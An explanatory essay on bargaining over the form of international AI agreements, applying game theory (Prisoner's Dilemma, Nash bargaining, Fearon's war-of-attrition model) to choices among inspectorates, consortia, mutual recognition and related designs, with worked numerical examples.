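# Bargaining over the form of international AI agreements

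## Why parties that want an agreement still disagree about its form

Under international agreements on artificial intelligence (AI), states accept common rules, mutual checks or joint projects for AI systems, mainly the most capable ones. Proposals multiplied after 2023 and range from a panel of scientists to a jointly owned laboratory. States that would all gain from an agreement can still fail to reach one, because each design divides the gain differently and each state holds out for the design that suits it. Political scientists treat this as a bargaining problem, separate from the more familiar worry that states will cheat.

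The *cooperative gain* is how much more the parties get in total with an agreement than without one. A party's *outside option* is what it gets if it does not join. The *agreement form* consists of the agreement's members, votes, scope, measure, verifier, legal force, duration and exit. The *Pareto frontier* is the set of outcomes in which no party can do better without another doing worse. Bargaining is easy short of the frontier, because some change would help every party. Once the parties reach it, only *distributive bargaining* remains, which is bargaining over how to divide a gain.

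Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, took his definition of a bargaining problem from the theorists John Nash and Thomas Schelling. In such a problem, several agreements are available that would hold once made, and every party prefers each of them to no agreement, but the parties rank them differently. The *enforcement problem* comes afterwards, when parties have to be kept to an agreement that each could gain by breaking.

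### The Prisoner's Dilemma and the Battle of the Sexes

Game theorists use two simple games to distinguish these obstacles. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the parties have already agreed on the terms. Suppose states A and B have promised to avoid a dangerous kind of AI training, and each can keep the promise or secretly break it. The payoffs are invented, with A's listed first.

| | B keeps | B cheats |
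|---|---|---|
| **A keeps** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A cheats** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If party B keeps the agreement, party A gets 4 by cheating and 3 by keeping it. If B cheats, A gets 2 by cheating and 1 by keeping the agreement. A therefore does better by cheating whatever B does. The same is true for B, so both cheat and get 2 each, when they would each have got 3 by keeping the agreement.

Writers on AI treaties often use this game. Lee, in *Why the U.S. and China can't hit the brakes on AI*, uses it to explain why neither Washington nor Beijing wants to slow down first. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) presents a similar, simple model with two states. If both act in good faith, they preserve the balance of power and avoid the major risks. A state that defects improves its chance of winning the race, but both states lose the safety they had gained.

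In the game called the Battle of the Sexes, a couple want to spend the evening together but prefer different entertainments. States A and B would face the same problem if a common safety standard were worthless unless both adopted it, and each preferred its own draft.

| | B backs A's draft | B backs B's draft |
|---|---|---|
| **A backs A's draft** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **A backs B's draft** | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |

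Once both states back A's draft, neither has a reason to cheat. Even B, which prefers its own draft, would fall from 1 to 0 by switching alone. The same holds for B's draft with the roles reversed, and the states disagree because they rank the two drafts in opposite order. If each has to choose without knowing what the other will do, there is also an equilibrium in which both randomize between the drafts. If B backs its own draft with probability *q*, A is indifferent between the drafts when 2(1 − *q*) = *q*, which gives *q* = 2/3. By symmetry, A also backs its own draft with probability 2/3. The two states then back the same draft only four times in nine, and each averages two-thirds of a point, which is less than the 1 point it would get if both backed the other's draft.

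Stein (1982), in *Coordination and collaboration*, and Snidal (1985), in *Coordination versus Prisoners' Dilemma*, used a similar contrast to divide international problems into types. On Fearon's account, Stein classed the superpowers' arms limitation talks as a cheating problem and conventions on radio and air traffic as coordination problems, while Stephen Krasner, who studied global communications, thought coordination problems were more common. Fearon objected to sorting problems this way because there are nearly always many ways to write a treaty, whatever its subject, so states must first choose one and then enforce it. He also thought that no two-by-two table represents bargaining well, since real talks involve offers, counteroffers and bluffs about the least each side would accept. In his own model, states that care more about the future find agreements easier to enforce but also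 have more reason to hold out for better terms.

Some evidence suggests that AI talks have this first stage. In *Beyond the AI arms race*, Turbov (2026) reports on 1,041 policy documents from major international bodies, including the United Nations, the OECD and the African Union. The bodies converge on aims such as accountability and data protection but disagree about mechanisms. Turbov is encouraged by this because different mechanisms can do the same job side by side. That is true of rules each region can run alone, but an inspectorate or a shared laboratory needs a single design. In *Global AI governance*, Roberts, Hine and colleagues (2024) found a sharper disagreement. AI capacity is so concentrated that a deal between China, the EU and the US might be enough to contain the main risks. But the EU put new regulation first, the US preferred light regulation and China mixed industry self-discipline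 with targeted laws. Even the G7 countries disagreed about what type of instrument to develop.

### Forms proposed for AI

*International AI Institutions* (Maas and Villalobos, 2023) groups forty-nine proposals for new AI bodies into seven models. Six forms matter most for a study of bargaining.

A scientific panel, such as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, collects evidence and reports to governments without telling them what to do. It provokes the least disagreement over who gets what because it distributes few benefits. However, critics cited by Maas and Villalobos doubt that scientists agree enough about AI's risks, or have enough access to company data, for such a panel to work.

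An inspectorate checks compliance, as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) does for civilian nuclear programmes. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) traces the prominence of an AI equivalent to spring 2023, when three founders of OpenAI called for an "IAEA for superintelligence efforts". In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2025) proposes an agency that would monitor national regulators and in time inspect data centres. A companion pact would bar states without a certified regulator from importing advanced chips.

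Under mutual recognition, each state licenses its own developers and honours other states' licences if they meet a common minimum standard. Aviation works partly this way. China, for example, accepts foreign flight crews' licences if they meet the standards of the International Civil Aviation Organization. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) makes the closest proposal for AI. It describes an organisation that would certify states rather than companies, and whose members would refuse AI products with supply chains that run through uncertified states. Trager returned to the plan in December 2026 in *Πώς να επιβραδύνετε τον αγώνα της τεχνητής νοημοσύνης*, a Foreign Affairs essay in Greek translation, and argued that governments could build such a body within months because it needs no foreign inspectors.

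Under two forms of agreement, the parties work on AI together. In a joint research body, they pool money for a shared laboratory modelled on the particle physics centre CERN, which *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) lists among the precedents that scholars invoke. A consortium goes further, because its members own shares in the project that builds the leading systems. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) proposes a consortium modelled on the satellite consortium Intelsat, whose members would ban frontier training runs outside the project.

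The last of the six forms, a bilateral channel, is the only one the US and China have taken up for AI. In September 2026 they agreed on a regular dialogue and a line for reporting incidents. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) points out that the arrangement has no verification or enforcement.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that some of the more ambitious forms, including Belfield's institutions and several rival schemes, depend on devices such as on-chip metering that are not ready for the purpose. Political support is also uneven. PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026) reports that more than thirty political leaders have endorsed an international AI agency, but the Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) described the US government as seeing no need for global controls and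 China as open to oversight within the United Nations. It is hard to tell from the outside whether a government that resists an agreement sees no gain in one or is holding out for a better form. The theory of bargaining applies only in the second case, because in the first there are no gains to divide.

### Who gains from each part of the form

The first disagreement is over membership, because the founders settle most of the other terms. A small group suits the leader and its allies. Forethought would begin with the US, the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, plus four countries that the chip supply chain depends on, and invite everyone else afterwards. Its founding group leaves out China because it presumes Washington would refuse to include China. Wide membership helps latecomers, but a leader may also want it. SCSP's *The Forum on AI Risk and Resilience (FAIRR)*, an American proposal,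 sought China's participation partly to keep China from gathering other states under rival rules.

With one vote per state, the many countries without advanced AI can outvote the few that have it. Weighted votes reverse this, and the outcome then depends heavily on how the weights are chosen. The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026) puts the US share of the world's AI computing capacity at roughly 75 per cent, China's at 15 and the EU's at about 5. Votes in those proportions would give the US a two-thirds majority on its own. SCSP would weight states by the number of large AI companies they host. Forethought would tie votes to investment and give the US 52 per cent, enough for ordinary decisions, while major ones would need two-thirds of the votes and the consent of two-thirds of the founders. Weights matter less when decisions must be unanimous. In the fusion project ITER, according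 to *Lit review of some international organisations*, the EU has 45 per cent of the votes and every other member has about 10, but many issues require everyone's consent. Trager and colleagues observe that even consensus tends to give powerful states more influence in practice.

An agreement's scope determines whose work it regulates. Trager and colleagues exclude AI built under direct state authority for military or intelligence purposes, so the states with the largest secret programmes would not have to bring them under the rules. Belfield estimates that a rule covering only frontier models would apply to five to ten companies. A rule covering all AI products would also apply to the followers' industries.

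The choice of measure affects which AI systems an agreement covers. Belfield uses the computing power spent on training, counted in floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic), and takes 10²⁶ as the emerging threshold. Trager and colleagues gave an example threshold a hundred times lower, 10²⁴. The lower threshold covers latecomers as well as leaders, and Lee suspects that some calls for restraint come from market leaders who would like latecomers to be covered. Any computing threshold also favours developers who get more out of each operation, and Belfield concedes that significant algorithmic improvements would weaken the case for his scheme. Tests of dangerous abilities would be more direct, but governments often learn what a model can do only after its developer has trained it.

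The choice of who verifies an agreement affects how well states can keep their secrets. Foreign inspectors would reassure a follower that the leader is complying, and might also help it learn about the leader's technology. Trager and colleagues cite research suggesting that some states used the IAEA to discover nuclear technology. If each state checks its own companies, the leader keeps its secrets, but other states have to trust what it reports. Hans Blix, when he ran the IAEA, compared this to a lift that only the owner of the house has inspected. States' positions do not always depend on whether they lead or follow, though. Chatham House holds that China cannot accept outside access to model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. CFR's *The U.S. is about to design an AI regulator* expects Brussels, London, Seoul and Tokyo to resist an American body funded by the industry.

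A binding treaty gives weaker states commitments they can hold a stronger state to. Voluntary standards leave strong states freer to change course, but governments can adopt them faster. Advocates of voluntary standards point to the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets standards against money laundering and lists the countries that fall short. An opinion article in Fortune (2026) credits the FATF framework with changing behaviour at scale without decades of treaty ratification. Trager notes that it began as a short paragraph in a 1989 G7 declaration and that about 200 jurisdictions have now committed to its standards. Voluntary standards without penalties like the FATF's listing have a poorer record. Roberts and colleagues report that fewer than a quarter of the states that backed UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics had worked with UNESCO on its policy tools. The FATF's penalties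 work through access to finance and markets, so they give states with large markets power that those states don't get from any voting rule.

A long agreement locks in the current distribution of power, which benefits a leader that expects to lose ground and hurts a follower that is catching up. Forethought proposes an interim treaty, with permanent terms due within five years of the arrival of AI that can do essentially all economically useful work, or by 2045, whichever comes first. The IAEA instead adjusts to changes in relative strength by guaranteeing board seats to whichever ten states are most advanced in atomic technology at the time. However, provisional terms can become lasting. Turbov gives the example of the OECD's AI principles, which were non-binding in 2019 and had become the reference point for national strategies by 2024.

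Easy exit favours the party with the best outside option, because that party can threaten to leave whenever it loses a vote. Forethought tries to weaken this threat from the US by proposing to give the leadership of every founding member access to switches that shut down the project's data centres. Trager and colleagues worry instead that one departure could lead to others. If certification requires each state to restrict trade with uncertified states, members benefit from staying, but if one key market leaves, others could follow, weakening or ending the regime.

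### A worked example with four forms

This example uses invented numbers to show the combined effect of these choices. State A leads in AI and state B is behind. Any agreement between them yields 100 units of benefit in total. Without one, each gets zero, so the whole 100 is gain from cooperation. The last column gives a plausible reason for each split.

| Agreement form | A's share | B's share | Reason for the split |
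|---|---|---|---|
| Consortium run by A | 70 | 30 | A directs the project; B gets access and a return on its stake |
| Agency with votes weighted by computing power | 60 | 40 | A wins most votes; B benefits from common rules |
| Mutual recognition of licences | 45 | 55 | B's companies enter A's market under B's own regulator |
| Inspectorate with equal votes | 30 | 70 | B can block A's proposals and check A's laboratories |

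All four forms lie on the Pareto frontier. A badly designed agency that gave A 40 and B 35 would fall below it, because mutual recognition gives both parties more.

Both states prefer any row to no agreement, but they rank the rows in opposite order. Each state receives only its own share of the total, and because the total is the same in every row, trying to maximise their joint gain would not help them choose. There is also no obvious compromise, because no row splits the gains evenly and the two rows closest to an even split favour different sides. Tossing a coin between the consortium and the inspectorate would give each state 50 on average, but the loser would have a strong reason to reopen the talks.

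Holding out can be rational. Suppose B offers the inspectorate, and A can either accept it and get 30 or insist on the consortium, which would give it 70, knowing that the talks collapse if B refuses. A does better by insisting if it thinks the chance that B will yield is above 30/70, or about 43 per cent. The same threshold applies to B when A offers the consortium. If both are that confident, both insist and both get nothing. A has less reason to hold out when the choice is between the two middle forms, because it would be risking a sure 45 to get 60 and would need to be 75 per cent confident that B would yield.

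Outside options reduce the number of forms both parties would accept, because each party will reject a form that gives it less than it could get on its own. If A could secure 50 on its own, it would refuse mutual recognition and the inspectorate, and the gain left to divide would shrink from 100 to 50. A *side payment* (money, access or a concession on another issue) can make a form acceptable to a party that would otherwise reject it. A might pay B 20 to accept the consortium, which leaves them with 50 each. But the parties may also disagree about the size of the payment, and B has to believe that A will go on paying once the consortium is running.

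### Developers as a third kind of party

The example includes only two states, but private companies do most AI development. Developers, the companies that make the most capable models, don't sign treaties, but they control information and access that most agreements need. According to CFR, outside evaluators see a model at the company's discretion and under a non-disclosure agreement. Lee and Hedlin's *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA* says that leading companies in the United States and China do not currently provide the information that the new communication line between Washington and Beijing would carry.

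Designers of institutions disagree about what role AI companies should have. SCSP would make large AI companies full voting members, with states holding twice the companies' combined votes. Under Forethought's design, companies could buy shares but not vote, and the institution would hire one or more of them to do the development. Tech Policy Press' *The world must decide how to govern AI* reports that the chief executives of three American developers published their own governance plans within five weeks in June and July 2026. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wanted compulsory outside testing backed by legal power to block a release, while Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed a body that the industry would fund.

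A developer's interests may differ from its government's, and the developer can change which form its government prefers without taking part in the talks. Suppose the leading company in state A dislikes the consortium, which would displace its own project, and its reluctance halves what the consortium produces. The consortium's value to A then falls from 70 to 35. The weighted agency, at 60, becomes A's best form, and even mutual recognition, at 45, is better for A than the consortium.

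## Formal models of bargaining over which agreement to adopt

In the example with four agreement forms, every form was worth 100 in total, so adding up the two states' gains did not help them choose. Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, multiplied the gains instead, and his solution is the agreement with the largest product. Each party's gain is what it would get from the agreement minus what it would get with no agreement.

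The table applies this rule to the four forms, with state A's outside option worth 0, 20 or 40. State B's outside option is worth 0 in every column.

| Agreement form (A's share, B's share) | A's outside option is 0 | A's outside option is 20 | A's outside option is 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consortium run by A (70, 30) | 2,100 | 1,500 | **900** |
| Agency with weighted votes (60, 40) | 2,400 | **1,600** | 800 |
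| Mutual recognition (45, 55) | **2,475** | 1,375 | 275 |
| Inspectorate with equal votes (30, 70) | 2,100 | 700 | A refuses |

When neither state has anything to fall back on, mutual recognition gives the largest product of the two states' payoffs. The solution moves to the weighted agency once A's outside option is worth more than 5, and to A's own consortium once it is worth more than 30. A gets this benefit without walking out. A's share rises in large jumps because there are few forms to choose from. For example, an outside option worth only 6 raises A's share by 15.

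Nash derived the rule of multiplying the parties' gains from conditions that any reasonable solution should meet. He assumed two highly rational bargainers of equal skill who know each other's preferences. They should not settle on an outcome if another would be better for both. If their positions are symmetric, they should gain equally. If they would choose a certain agreement from a long list, they should still choose it from a shorter list that includes it. The units in which each party measures its gains should not affect which agreement they choose.

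Only the agreement with the largest product meets all these conditions. This can be proved by choosing units in which that agreement gives each party 1 point. No other agreement can then give the two parties more than 2 points in total. If one did, a lottery with a small chance of it and a large chance of (1, 1) would have a larger product than (1, 1). All the available agreements therefore fit inside a larger, symmetric set in which the highest total is 2 points. In that set, the parties would choose (1, 1), because it is efficient and treats them alike. Removing the extra options leaves (1, 1) available, so they still choose it.

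The proof assumes that the parties can use lotteries, which may not be possible in a choice among four treaties. With worthless outside options, a one-third chance of the weighted agency and a two-thirds chance of mutual recognition would give each state 50 on average. The product of their gains would be 2,500, which is higher than for any single form. Side payments can replace lotteries. Nash showed that parties who can pay each other freely, and value money alike, end up with equal gains over their outside options. In the example, A would then get 50, 60 or 70, depending on its outside option, and the states could adopt any of the four forms and settle the difference in cash. The form therefore determines who gains only to the extent that side payments are difficult.

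Deciding what counts as an outside option is also a problem. Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein (1989), in *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining*, separated what a party gets while talks continue from what it gets by leaving for good. They found that the payoff from leaving matters only if it is larger than the share the party would get by staying. Suppose that A and B would otherwise split a gain of 100 equally. A cannot credibly threaten to leave for 40 when it can stay and get 50. If A could get 60 by leaving, B would have to give it 60 and keep 40. Binmore, Shaked and Sutton (1989), in *An outside option experiment*, called it naive to put outside options straight into Nash's formula, and their laboratory results favoured the rule that these options matter only when they are better than staying.

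For AI, which case applies depends on where A's 20 or 40 comes from. A leading state's own AI programme keeps running during the talks, so its benefits belong in Nash's formula. A rival bloc formed without B would benefit A only after A had left the talks, so those benefits should not affect the split unless they are large enough to make A prefer leaving.

### Commitment and patience

Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, doubted that the logic of the situation determines a result. If both sides know which agreements the other would accept, then for any agreement in that range, at least one side would concede more if it had to, and the other side knows this. He therefore looked at tactics and argued that bargaining power often comes from giving up one's own freedom to concede.

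His example was a buyer to whom a house is worth $20,000. The buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Paying more would now cost him more than the house is worth, so the seller has to accept $16,000 or lose the sale. Governments can commit themselves in similar ways. If a president's negotiating position is fixed in law and the legislature won't meet again in time to change it, the other side can see that the position is firm. Leaders can also make public statements that would make any later concession humiliating.

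If both sides do this, they may rule out every form of agreement. Suppose A's legislature lets it join only the consortium or the weighted agency, while B's permits only mutual recognition or the inspectorate. No form is left, although all four would benefit both. *Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment* (Dutta, 2024) formalizes Schelling's idea in a model where backing down is costly. The parties either make compatible demands and agree at once, or make incompatible demands and one backs down after a delay.

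Schelling also noticed that negotiators tend to stop at round numbers, precedents and simple principles, which he later called focal points. A union can hold firm at $2.00 more easily than at $2.07½, unless it can derive the second figure from a principle such as profit sharing. Focal points help most when there is only one. In a dispute over how to divide votes in an AI agency, "one state, one vote" and "votes in proportion to computing power" are both simple principles, and each favours a different side.

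Ariel Rubinstein's 1982 model shows how much patience alone can affect a bargain. Two parties take turns proposing how to divide a gain, and each refusal delays agreement. In the only equilibrium, they agree immediately and the more patient party gets more. If offers follow each other quickly, a party that discounts the future by 5 per cent a year gets two-thirds of the gain when the other party discounts it by 10 per cent. The model also gave Nash's rule a firmer basis. *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling* (Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky, 1986) proved that as the pressure to settle becomes negligible, the outcome of alternating offers approaches Nash's solution, provided the modeller chooses the right disagreement point.

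Rubinstein assumes that there are only two parties and that they can divide the gain as finely as they like, and both assumptions fit AI agreements badly. With three parties, all of whom must consent, any division can be an equilibrium if they are moderately patient. For the second assumption, Binmore and colleagues' survey gives the example of two parties who can split a dollar only into whole cents. If both are patient enough that waiting one round costs them less than a cent, every division is again a possible equilibrium. Choosing among four institutions is much coarser than splitting a dollar into cents, so patience no longer guarantees a quick agreement or a particular share.

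### Fearon's two-stage model

In Fearon's 1998 model, two states can adopt either of two deals, *x* and *y*, and state 1 prefers *x* while state 2 prefers *y*. In the first stage, a war of attrition, each state waits for the other to concede. Fearon justified this by noting that a government may find it very difficult to assemble domestic support for a new offer, so real negotiators often just hold out. In the second stage, the states carry out the deal, and each can cheat.

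A deal *z* gives state 1 a benefit of *z* per year and state 2 a benefit of 1 − *z*. A state that cheats while the other complies gets *a* per year, which is more than 1. If both cheat, or while they are still arguing over terms, state 1 loses *c*₁ per year and state 2 loses *c*₂. Fearon treats the state with the lower *c* as the more powerful because it loses less without an agreement. Both states discount later payoffs at a rate *r*. When *r* is low, they care a lot about the future, which political scientists call a long *shadow of the future*. The *detection lag*, Δ, is the time before the other side can detect a violation and respond.

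To find out which deals will hold, he assumed that any detected violation ends cooperation for good. The punishment is severe, but he chose it for convenience and his main results do not depend on it. If state 1 complies forever, it gets *z* per year, which is worth *z*/*r* today. If it cheats, it gets *a* per year until the lag runs out and then loses *c*₁ per year for ever, which is worth

[*a*(1 − e^(−*r*Δ)) − *c*₁e^(−*r*Δ)] / *r*.

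Complying is at least as good as cheating if *r*Δ is no larger than ln[(*a* + *c*₁)/(*a* − *z*)]. The calculation for state 2 is the same except that it gets 1 − *z* from the deal. Since both states must be willing to comply, the deal is enforceable only if

*r*Δ ≤ the smaller of ln[(*a* + *c*₁)/(*a* − *z*)] and ln[(*a* + *c*₂)/(*a* − 1 + *z*)].

A deal is easier to enforce when the states are patient, cheating is detected quickly and brings little gain, and a breakdown would do serious harm. A lopsided deal is harder to enforce because the state with the smaller share has more reason to cheat, although a state that would suffer badly from a breakdown will accept a worse deal.

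Now go back to the first stage, and suppose that both deals are enforceable. The prize for outlasting the other side is the difference between the two deals, year after year, which is worth (*x* − *y*)/*r*. Each year of waiting costs state 1 the *y* it could have had by conceding, plus *c*₁. In the equilibria with delay, neither state knows when the other will give way, but each knows the odds, and these make it indifferent between conceding now and waiting a little longer. The yearly rate at which state 2 concedes, multiplied by the prize, must therefore equal state 1's cost of waiting. This gives a rate of *r*(*y* + *c*₁)/(*x* − *y*) for state 2 and, by the same reasoning, *r*(1 − *x* + *c*₂)/(*x* − *y*) for state 1. The expected delay is 1 divided by the sum of the two rates:

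(*x* − *y*) / (*r*[1 + *c*₁ + *c*₂ − (*x* − *y*)]).

Since *r* is in the denominator, more patient states take longer to agree. They value the better deal more, because they will enjoy it for longer, and they mind the wait less.

### A worked example

The following example uses invented numbers to illustrate how the two stages interact. Deal *x* gives state 1 a share of 0.7, and deal *y* gives it 0.3. Without an agreement, state 1 loses 0.2 per year and state 2 loses 0.4, so state 2 is the weaker bargainer. Cheating yields 1.5 per year.

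| Discount rate | Expected delay | Longest lag at which *x* holds | Longest lag at which *y* holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 1.7 years | 2.3 years | 1.7 years |
| 0.10 | 3.3 years | 4.6 years | 3.5 years |
| 0.05 | 6.7 years | 9.2 years | 7.0 years |

Halving the discount rate doubles both the lag that each deal can tolerate and the time the states spend arguing. At a rate of 0.10, there is a 22 per cent chance that they are still deadlocked after five years. An immediate agreement would be worth 10 to the two states together, but each can expect only 3 from holding out, the same as it would get by conceding on the first day. Their combined expected loss from delay is therefore 4, which equals the value of the prize they are competing for.

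The detection lag affects which state gets the deal it prefers, as well as whether the agreement lasts. With the discount rate still at 0.10, if a violation takes three years to detect, both deals are enforceable and the states hold out against each other. If it takes four years, state 1 would cheat on *y*, so only *x* would hold. State 2, the weaker state, then gains nothing by holding out for *y*, the deal it prefers, and in any efficient equilibrium it accepts *x* at once. If detection takes five years, neither deal is worth signing.

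State 2 therefore wants better verification both because it makes violations less likely and because it keeps *y*, the deal state 2 prefers, enforceable. State 1 would do best if detection were good enough to enforce *x* but too slow to enforce *y*. A stronger state that resists intrusive inspections may be trying to protect its secrets, its share of the gains from an agreement, or both.

Lags of three or four years look generous for AI, because a secret project could gain a great deal in that time. If cheating yielded 5 per year instead of 1.5, *x* would hold only with a lag under about 1.4 years and *y* only with a lag under about one year. With the original numbers, a compromise giving state 1 a share of about 0.56 would survive a lag of nearly six years, longer than either *x* or *y* would. The lopsided terms that a state might hold out for are therefore harder to enforce than a compromise.

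### Which state gives way

State 1 is stronger because it loses half as much as state 2 from going without an agreement. Oddly, at a discount rate of 0.10, it still concedes first 58 per cent of the time, because it concedes at a rate of 0.175 per year and state 2 at 0.125.

This happens because each state must concede at a rate that keeps the other indifferent between waiting and giving in. Waiting hurts state 2 more, so state 2 will keep waiting only if it thinks state 1 is quite likely to give in soon. State 1 will wait even if state 2 is less likely to give in soon, so state 2 can concede more slowly. The logic is correct, but the result is hard to believe as an account of power. It comes from assuming that each state knows exactly how much waiting hurts the other.

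Fearon also analyzed a version with private information. Each state knows its own cost of going without an agreement, but knows only that the other's is equally likely to be anywhere between 1 and 2. The winner gets everything. In equilibrium, a state with cost *c* holds out for (1/*r*) × ln[*c*/(2(*c* − 1))] years. At a discount rate of 0.10, a state with a cost of 2 gives in immediately, one with a cost of 1.5 lasts about four years and one with a cost of 1.1 lasts about seventeen. The more powerful state now wins, as one would expect. The delay reveals which state that is, because going without an agreement for four years is fairly convincing evidence that a state can manage without one, while any state can simply claim that it can.

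More patience still means more delay in this version, because halving the discount rate *r* doubles the expected time to agreement, but Fearon's published figure for that time is too high. He gives it as (ln 8 − 1)/*r*, or about 1.08/*r*, which is the average time at which the more stubborn state would have given in. The talks end when the first state gives in, and under his equilibrium strategies this takes (1 − ln 2)/*r* on average, or about 0.31/*r*. At a discount rate of 0.10, the expected wait is about three years, not eleven.

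### How far the result depends on the assumptions

The model's results depend heavily on restricting the states to two deals. If the states could propose any division and had full information, they would normally agree at once, as in Rubinstein's model. Fearon reports that, with private information, theorists have found some equilibria in which patient bargainers settle immediately and others in which they delay even longer. He concludes only that compromise offers may make stalemates rarer without ruling them out.

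Delay can also occur when both sides are fully informed and can offer any split. In *Perfect Equilibria in a Negotiation Model* (Busch and Wen, 1995), the parties' actions between offers affect their payoffs, as when two states keep racing while they negotiate. Sufficiently patient parties may then delay agreement, but the length of the delay depends on the payoffs during the disagreement, not on the discount factor, so greater patience does not always lead to longer stalemates.

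Another difficulty is that the war of attrition has many equilibria, including some in which one state concedes at the start and nobody wastes anything. Powell, in *Commitment Problems and Shifting Power as a Cause of Conflict*, objects to explanations of war that rely on a bad equilibrium when a better one exists, unless they also explain why the parties end up in the bad one. The same objection applies to stalled treaties. Powell also doubts that private information can explain very long conflicts. A quarter of civil wars last a decade or more, and by then each side has usually learned what the other can do.

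Fearon's model also allows for quick agreement. In one of his illustrations, the states' losses from having no agreement are large compared with the difference between the deals. With a discount rate of 10 per cent, the states settle within a year about 63 per cent of the time, even in the most wasteful equilibrium. Stalemates are also shorter if the gains from cooperation will soon run out. Central banks tend to agree quickly on a joint intervention in currency markets, for example, whereas border disputes can last for generations. This is an argument for temporary AI agreements, such as the interim treaty that Forethought proposes, as long as the parties believe that the next round of talks will reopen the terms. If they expect the interim terms to last, they have as much reason to hold out as they would over a permanent agreement.

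Adding more parties has mixed effects. If a state holds out too long, the others may go ahead without it, and this risk works like a higher discount rate. Fearon cites the talks on the Single European Act, in which France and Germany raised the prospect of a free trade area of their own whenever negotiations with Britain stalled. The threat works only against a state the others can do without, so it would be weak against the United States or China in an agreement on frontier AI.

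### When states do not bargain seriously

If no deal is enforceable, the states have no reason to argue about terms. One of them may as well give the other the better terms, since it does not intend to keep the deal. Fearon therefore expected such states to discuss how to make monitoring possible, make vague agreements for political purposes, or not hold talks at all.

Studies of negotiations suffer from a selection effect. Serious talks take place mainly where governments already think they can enforce an agreement, so researchers will find the parties arguing mostly about terms and may wrongly conclude that cheating matters little in general. In a related argument about completed treaties, George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom said that states choose commitments only as demanding as they expect to be able to enforce, so a good record of compliance may show only that the commitments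 were easy. Similarly, a vague declaration on AI could mean that governments see no way to enforce anything stronger, or that they are deadlocked over terms, and readers cannot tell which from its text.

World trade talks fit Fearon's account of when states bargain hard. In the Kennedy Round, governments made the key concessions in May 1967, just before the US administration's negotiating authority from Congress expired. During the Uruguay Round, the United States and the European Community let three such deadlines pass while each waited for the other to make concessions on farm subsidies. Fear of cheating was not the main obstacle in either round. Fearon argued that governments bargained so hard because they expected the resulting rules to bind them.

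To get around the selection effect, Fearon studied US–Soviet arms control in the 1950s and 1960s as a whole, not only the talks that took place. In the 1950s the Soviet Union refused on-site inspections because it feared spying. When an American envoy denied any intention to spy, Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, told him, "You can't stop the mouse from going for the cheese." The United States replied that no agreement was enforceable without inspections, and neither side negotiated very seriously. John Foster Dulles, the US Secretary of State, was more interested in winning over public opinion.

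Serious bargaining began when monitoring became easier. Each side could detect the other's atmospheric nuclear tests without inspectors, and in 1963 both agreed to ban such tests. Reconnaissance satellites then let each side count the other's missiles. In the talks that led to the SALT I agreements of 1972, the main disputes were over which missiles to count, what relative levels to set, and how many anti-missile systems each side could have and where. The theory predicts this order, in which problems with enforcement first prevent serious talks and disagreement over terms then becomes the main obstacle.

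Fearon thought that bargaining was the greater obstacle even in the 1950s, and that better monitoring alone would not have produced an agreement. Matthew Evangelista, who studied the disarmament talks, had concluded that most American officials preferred an unlimited arms race to any agreement they could imagine reaching, which would mean there was no gain from cooperation to divide. But in a memo of June 1955, Dulles argued that the Soviet economy could not keep up with American military production indefinitely. He wrote that this gave the United States its greatest bargaining power, which "should not be cheaply relinquished". Fearon took this to mean that Dulles saw the race as costly but worth continuing until the other side gave way.

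The memo is good evidence of how Dulles reasoned but weaker evidence for the model, because it does not show what terms he was waiting for or whether Moscow would have accepted any of them. A single case also cannot show whether the superpowers would have settled sooner if they had cared less about the future. Fearon admitted that governments' discount rates are very hard to measure, but statistical studies of treaties have since tested the idea more systematically.

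### The dispute over relative gains

Some political scientists instead argue that a state may refuse a deal that benefits it because its rival would benefit more and could use the advantage later. Joseph Grieco, the best-known advocate of this view, applied it to trade talks between the United States and the European Community. This concern about a rival's gains is an obvious worry about AI, since a follower that gained access to a leader's technology might catch up.

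Fearon agreed that a state's fear of another's larger gain could block an agreement but thought that Grieco and others had misdescribed the problem. He argued that state A worries about B's larger gain only because B cannot credibly promise not to exploit it. This is a commitment problem, as cheating is, but a harder one because retaliation may no longer work once power has shifted. The problem also requires that the states be unable to divide the gain in a way that preserves the current balance of power between them. If they could, A would ask for a larger share. If they cannot because they disagree over the terms, the relative-gains problem depends on a bargaining problem.

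He also questioned the evidence from Grieco's cases and from a similar study by Michael Mastanduno of trade with Japan. Governments in these cases did bargain hard over who would gain more, but they were mainly concerned about the prosperity of their own industries, not about future threats from a trading partner. A government that demands a bigger share for its technology companies is engaging in ordinary distributive bargaining. Showing that relative gains blocked a deal would require evidence that leaders feared the deal would lead to military danger or economic extortion.

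Grieco replied that states sometimes do receive unequal gains, and that it is implausible to assume they will routinely bargain away their concerns about this. Fearon dismissed this reply as mere assertion because it does not explain when bargaining would fail to remove those concerns. But he allowed that cautious states that are very unsure how an agreement would affect the balance of power might prefer no agreement to any division of the expected gains.

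In Powell's model, two parties divide a stream of benefits, and each can use force or some other costly means to impose a division. They can commit to how they will share today's benefits but not later ones. Bargaining breaks down if the shift in power is larger than the bargaining surplus, which is the total minus what the two could secure separately. Suppose the total is 100, A can secure 40 by acting now and B can secure 20, so the surplus is 40. If waiting would let B secure 70, the most B can credibly leave for A is 30. A therefore does better by acting now, even though both have complete information and there is a surplus to share.

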